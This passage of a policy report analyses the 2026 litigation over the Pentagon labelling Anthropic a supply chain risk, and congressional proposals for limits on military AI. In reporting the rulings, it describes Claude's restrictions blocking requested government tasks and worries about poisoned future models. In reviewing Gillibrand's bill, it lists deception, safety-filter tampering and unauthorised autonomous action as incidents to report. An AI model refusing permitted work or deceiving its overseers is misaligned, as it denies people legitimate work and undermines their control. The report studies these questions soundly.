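| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
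| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation still in force |

The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that Anthropic's terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law required, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

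### The California judgment for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March. In her injunction, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. A supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on a contract term. The government had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. It had no evidence of such a plan and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

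The California court also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The Pentagon had used Claude under these restrictions for about two years and had given the company a Top Secret clearance. The first threat of a designation came only after the dispute became public. Michael wrote to Anthropic on March 4, one day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. This is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not regard the company as a saboteur.

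The government had also broken its own procedures. Anthropic got no chance to respond before the designation, although it could easily have corrected the misunderstanding about remote access. The risk assessment should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

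The judgment protects a supplier from punishment but not the limits themselves. Lin stressed that the Pentagon can still choose its suppliers and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She did not decide whether the two restrictions were wise, or whether Anthropic could have obtained a court order to stop a forbidden use. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, as well as its claims against several agencies.

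The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) objected that the judgment discounts what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a critical supplier. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The best evidence for his argument is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. Michael said Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander could reasonably reject that arrangement. But Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it, so a commander who didn't call would have broken a promise but could have kept using the model.

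### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Anthropic challenged the second designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, as the 2018 law requires. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

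The D.C. Circuit then decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic's many outside supporters included former military leaders, civil liberties organisations and employees of OpenAI and Google.

The majority read the 2018 law more broadly than Lin had read Section 3252. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and in the majority's view it doesn't require a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

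Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The appeals court's majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on old versions forever. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

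The point about training is technically sound. A developer could make its next model refuse more military requests, and testers might miss some of those refusals. But this is true of every commercial model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version. The examples of refused requests are also weaker evidence than they seem. The California judgment describes one in which a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

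The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It found that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless, because the company later received the Pentagon's evidence, responded and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3. It thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" without studying every possible use of Claude by every contractor. On free speech, it found that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin had found that the company's public criticism was a substantial reason.

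Bot Mutiny reports that Henderson would have limited the law to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", which suggests that Congress meant similar conduct. On this view, it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Henderson warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

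This seems a serious risk for OpenAI, whose classifiers give it more control over a working model than Anthropic had. If motive is irrelevant, a filter that blocks a lawful request could count as denying the product's function. OpenAI's main protection is that the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement, but a future secretary might not agree to it. The ruling therefore discourages suppliers from building safeguards that could detect and stop a breach.

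### What the courts left undecided

The two results can both stand because they concern different statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252. Anthropic can therefore work with civilian agencies, and with military contractors on unrelated business. But the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

Neither court decided whether a supplier can enforce a use restriction that the Pentagon has accepted and then broken, who interprets "autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance" in a signed contract, or whether a supplier has a right to inspect the logs. The D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion based on Anthropic's refusal to drop its terms, so the ruling doesn't establish that every supplier with a use restriction is a supply chain risk, but it leaves the Secretary wide discretion to decide which ones are.

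On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

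Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few requests for rehearing by the full court. No decision on the petition was publicly known by early December 2026.

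## Who should set the limit: the supplier, the military or the legislature?

The courts in the Anthropic cases decided whether the Pentagon could shut out a supplier that insisted on its own limits, but not who should set limits on military AI. Suppliers base their claim to set those limits on what they know about their models, and the Pentagon bases its claim on its authority over military operations. Critics of both think Congress should decide.

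### What the supplier knows

A developer has usually tested its model far more than any customer has. It has seen which tasks the model fails at, how people get around its safeguards and what has gone wrong for other customers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei relied on this kind of knowledge in February 2026 when he refused to drop the exclusion of fully autonomous weapons. He argued publicly that the best current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He also accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions.

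Other manufacturers set limits without causing a political crisis. An aircraft maker states the speed above which the wings may fail, and air forces generally stay below it. But the limit is a warning, and a pilot can decide to exceed it in an emergency. Anthropic wanted a contractual prohibition, which the company's technical knowledge alone cannot justify.

A developer also knows less about the weapon than about its own model. An image recogniser that often confuses lorries with radar vehicles might be acceptable over a desert without lorries, or in a weapon with an interlock that the developer has never seen. If unreliability is the reason for a ban, the ban should end once trials show that the system meets an agreed error rate.

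Concerns about reliability do not justify Anthropic's other exclusion, mass domestic surveillance, because a model could analyse Americans' data very accurately. Amodei argued instead that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. He may well be right, but engineers have no special authority on that question, and the natural remedy is for Congress to change the law.

### Why the Pentagon wants the final word

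Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and officers answer to both, but nobody elects a supplier's board. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and the Pentagon's lawyers warned that the company's models might fail troops in combat.

The practical side of this argument gets stronger as a force buys more models. Suppose a headquarters uses five models from five companies with different usage policies, and passes the output of each to the next. The strictest policy could then stop an operation that none of the companies had in mind. If a filter blocked an urgent request by mistake, the officer who made it would need an answer within seconds from people who might not have clearance to hear the question.

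However, Congress can claim democratic authority as well as the Pentagon. No US statute specifies how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs. That standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite or waive. Where the law has no specific rule, a contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the department that wants to use the system, even though the phrase sounds like a promise to follow legislators' rules.

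### Why contracts are a poor substitute for law

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate whichever side wins the negotiation. A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If the Pentagon promises OpenAI not to use its model to track Americans, it can still track them with a model from a company that didn't ask for that promise, whereas a statute would cover both models.

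OpenAI's change to its surveillance clause in March illustrates the problem. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Altman then announced the new wording on social media. Tillipman points out that no formal legal review prompted the change, and a company under different commercial pressure could weaken its terms just as quickly.

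Individual negotiations are also becoming more important because the administration is cutting back the Federal Acquisition Regulation, in what it calls the most significant reform in the regulation's 41-year history. When a standard protection disappears, suppliers have to negotiate for it themselves, and a small company will usually get less than OpenAI would.

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle questions about surveillance and lethal targeting. A statute can require human supervision of a munition, but the contract would still need to specify how the fuze should respond to a lost signal, because a statute can't sensibly cover that detail.

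### Do fixed limits help rivals or go out of date?

Another objection to limits, whoever sets them, is that an enemy will not accept the same restrictions. This fear is behind the phrase "speed wins" in Hegseth's January AI strategy. Suppose 20 attack drones approach a ship at 50 metres per second, and a sailor must spend 15 seconds approving each shot. The drones could fly 15 kilometres in the five minutes needed to approve 20 shots, so a strict approval rule could lead to the loss of the ship.

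Directive 3000.09 already exempts this kind of defence from senior review, so a limit can allow for speed where it is essential. The case for an exemption is weaker for an attack on a parked radar, which will probably still be there in a minute. It is weaker still for domestic surveillance, because a rival that is willing to monitor its own citizens gains no obvious advantage in combat.

Fixed limits can also become obsolete. If Congress had written a maximum error rate for image recognisers into law three years ago, that rate might now be far too lenient. This is a good argument against putting numbers in statutes, but not against a law that requires an official to set a number for each weapon, sign it and have it tested, because the official can choose a stricter number for the next weapon.

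### What Congress already requires

Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons instead of setting limits on them. It does this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. Basumallik and colleagues trace three steps in the acts for successive years:

- **2024:** The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons.
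- **2025:** It must report every year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.
- **2026:** Section 1061 requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's senior review. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason and state how long officials expect the waiver to last.

Committee members may therefore know how many weapons have gone through the review, even though the public does not. Waiver notices must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the law does not require anyone to publish them. If the Pentagon has quietly updated the directive since President Trump's June memorandum, it must also brief the committees.

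All three duties apply after the decision, so a munition that receives a waiver on June 1 could be in combat for most of the month before Congress hears about it. Section 1061 also doesn't clearly require a second notice if officials expect a waiver to last six months and then let it run for three years. Basumallik and colleagues warn that older waivers might not appear in the yearly reports either. They suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date.

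The 2026 act also required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. The committee's report, due on January 31, 2027, must include a strategy for adopting advanced AI with guardrails that maintain "appropriate human decision-making". The committee has no dedicated staff or budget and needs to meet only once every three months. The deadline for creating it was April 1, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed.

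Section 1513 of the same act is a more promising model for rules on suppliers. It requires a security framework for military AI that covers dangers such as poisoned training data, and it requires the Pentagon to apply that framework to contractors by amending its purchasing rules or taking similar action. Congress could impose a use restriction the same way, so that suppliers would not have to negotiate it individually. But section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

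### The Senate and House texts for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act on June 10, 2026, five days after its House counterpart approved a shorter version. The committee's text, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has separate sections on acquiring autonomous weapons and on human oversight of the use of force. The table compares the two drafts as Arms Control Today and Basumallik and colleagues describe them. "None reported" means neither source mentions such a provision.

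| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | Preserve existing human command responsibility |
| Means to intervene | Human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Procedures to identify who is responsible for terminating the use of force |
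| Records | Data and logic behind target selection | None reported |
| Testing | Criteria in law, with a duty on the Pentagon's operational test director | No specific criteria reported |
| Incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | No comparable repository reported |
| Nuclear launch | No autonomy or AI in the decision to launch or detonate | None reported |
| Directive 3000.09 | Writes the existing review into law | Orders an update within a year of enactment |

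The Senate draft is much closer to a capability ceiling, but it does not oppose autonomous weapons, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the draft's text on weapons follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

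"Ultimate human responsibility" could still mean very little during an attack. A commander who launches a munition and takes the blame for its mistakes has accepted responsibility, even if nobody can stop the munition after launch. The duty to include a means of intervention is stricter. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a continuous radio link, but a weapon that must allow intervention may need one. A munition that disarms itself when enemy jamming cuts the link might meet a requirement for a means of termination, although an operator could hardly control it manually at that moment. The final wording would have to settle this, because it could decide whether the army may buy munitions that finish an attack without contact with an operator.

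The duty to keep records raises a similar problem. The munition can transmit its target's position and image before impact, but a neural network has no readable "logic" to store. A workable rule would require storing the sensor data, the software version and the confidence score, so that investigators could rerun the decision. The testing duty is clearer, but the office that would carry it out has lost more than half its staff.

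The House draft leaves most of these subjects to the Pentagon. Its requirement to identify the people who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force is still useful, because investigators would know who held those roles. But the draft's one-year deadline is much longer than the 90 days in the June memorandum, and the draft would let the Pentagon decide the content of the new policy.

Neither draft satisfies everyone who wanted Congress to act. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the steps in Congress leave important gaps in protecting civilians. Arms Control Today notes that the Senate committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. That lack of detail is serious because surveillance is where the OpenAI contract most needs support from a statute.

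### What an incident repository could reveal

The proposed repository could be among the most useful parts of the Senate draft, because rare faults are hard for a single unit to detect. Suppose five commands each launch 200 munitions, and one launch in 500 ends in an attack on the wrong kind of vehicle. Each command has only about a 6% chance of seeing two or more such attacks, so most would treat a single case as bad luck. Across all 1,000 launches, the chance of at least two is about 59%, and someone comparing the reports could then notice a shared feature, such as the same antenna mast on both vehicles.

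Reports of near misses would reveal patterns sooner, since operators may abort several wrong attacks for each one that goes ahead. But a unit has little reason to report an error that nobody else saw, especially if the report could end an officer's career. Civil aviation deals with this by giving some protection to people who report their own mistakes, and a military repository would probably need similar protection.

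The repository would also miss some breaches of a use restriction. If a unit connects a planning assistant to its drones without permission and nothing goes wrong, there is no system failure or near miss to record. To catch these breaches, the definition of an incident would have to include use outside the approved conditions.

### Gillibrand's bill

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2 as S. 4656, would cover general-purpose models as well as weapons. Its "high-consequence" uses of AI include autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, some cyber operations and certain analysis of people in the United States. A planning assistant that recommends targets would therefore need approval, even though Directive 3000.09 excludes it.

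Before a high-consequence use could begin, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had met minimum requirements. These include realistic testing, legal review, documented limitations, shutdown procedures, and logs good enough for an investigation. The requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application", so officials could decide that one wasn't relevant.

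The bill would require one senior signature where the directive's review requires three, but it is stricter in other ways. It covers operator-supervised weapons, including the ship and base defences that are exempt from the directive's review, and it would require notice to Congress 15 days before deployment. The notice would have to describe the mission, operating environment, intended targets, test results, safeguards and accountable people, which would in effect give Congress a summary of the capability ceiling.

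But the Pentagon must give notice only before it first deploys a *category* of application. Once it has reported that it uses AI to recommend targets, it could argue that a second, less reliable product belongs to the same category and needs no notice. In extraordinary circumstances, it could also notify Congress up to 48 hours after deployment. The provision would not give Congress the power to block a deployment.

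The bill's definition of a contract includes any "other agreement" for training, hosting, integrating or providing an AI model for the Pentagon's use. That seems broad enough to cover other transaction agreements, and perhaps a developer's deal with an integrator such as Palantir. However, the duties of a "covered contractor" would apply only to companies with a frontier model, and the defence secretary would designate which models count.

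The incidents that suppliers must report under the bill also include stolen model weights, poisoned training data, tampering with safety filters, serious security flaws, and previously undisclosed behaviour such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The secretary can add anything that requires timely notice, so the list seems designed mainly to keep the Pentagon informed about its suppliers. Mandatory disclosure uses a supplier's knowledge better than a veto would, because it leaves the military to decide how to respond to what the company finds.

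The list is much less helpful when the military is at fault, because it has no category for an agency that breaks an agreed use restriction unless the secretary chooses to add one. Arms Control Today reports that Senator Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting and from the decision to launch, but the Senate committee left targeting out.

### Where the 2027 act stands

No final text of the act was publicly known by early December 2026. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in mid-July because of the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, as Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, and tied it to a disputed voter identification bill. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress has urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the final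 act.

Leaders of both chambers were close to finishing a compromise at the start of December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the compromise could appear within days, with new export controls on AI chips. It is not clear from that report which provisions on autonomous weapons survived. Until the text is published, a supplier or programme office should treat the Senate's requirements as a proposal and section 1061 as the law.

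### Who can change each limit, and who can enforce it?

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | How fast | In public? | Who can compel compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's safeguards | The supplier, unless the contract requires approval | Hours or days | Rarely | The supplier, while it runs the model |
| A contract | Both parties | Days, as OpenAI showed in March | Only what they choose to release | A board or court, usually later and for money |
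| Pentagon policy | The department's leaders | Weeks if they want to | The 2023 directive is public, but approvals are not | Superiors in the chain of command |
| A statute | Congress and the president | Usually a year or more | Yes, apart from classified annexes | Congress, through funding and hearings, and sometimes the courts |

A statute is the slowest of the four to change, which is a weakness for technical details but an advantage for a limit meant to restrain the government. It is also the only one the Pentagon can't change alone or with a willing supplier.

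A limit set by law isn't certain to be enforced. Individual members of Congress generally can't sue the Pentagon for ignoring a statute, and a foreign civilian harmed by an unlawful strike would struggle to bring a case in a US court.

Congress has a stronger tool in its control of funding. The Senate committee's bill would withhold certain funds until the Pentagon delivers a report on how it buys software, and would limit travel money for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Congress could restrict funds in the same way when a notice about an autonomous weapon is overdue. It could also forbid spending on a particular use, and officials tend to take such bans seriously because violating them can be a crime.

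Congress should decide which uses need a person's approval, which are forbidden and what the Pentagon must report. The Pentagon can then set the numerical limits for each weapon, since it knows the mission, and suppliers can be required to disclose where their models fail. Suppliers could still refuse to sell, but they would no longer be the main protection against surveillance or untested weapons.

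### Sunset clauses and waivers

Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause if Congress chooses detailed rules like the Senate's. The rules would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them, so legislators would have to review how they had worked. This addresses the worry about obsolete limits, but it makes the limits depend on Congress acting in time. In 2026 the defence bill stalled over Iran and became tied to voter identification, so a limit due for renewal that year could have lapsed because of a dispute unrelated to autonomous weapons.

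Congress could get most of the benefit of an expiry date without letting the limits expire. The law could require a public review every two years, with a guaranteed vote on any changes the Pentagon requests. Exceptions to the limits could expire automatically, so that the stricter rule would remain if legislators did nothing.

Congress faces a similar choice about waivers. The Senate draft would write the directive's review into law but doesn't directly address the existing waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the waiver would survive. If it didn't, and an enemy's new jammer made approved weapons useless in the middle of a war, the Pentagon might have to ask Congress for permission. Basumallik and colleagues suggest Congress could preserve the power to waive parts of the policy.

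The waiver could be narrower than the one in the directive. For example, the law could let the Deputy Secretary postpone the senior review of the radar-hunting munition for 90 days, but still require the legal review and the tests of its boundary and abort command. The notice to Congress could be due within two days instead of 30, and a second postponement could require a vote. Commanders would get the weapon quickly, but officials would still have to complete the review for commanders to keep using it.
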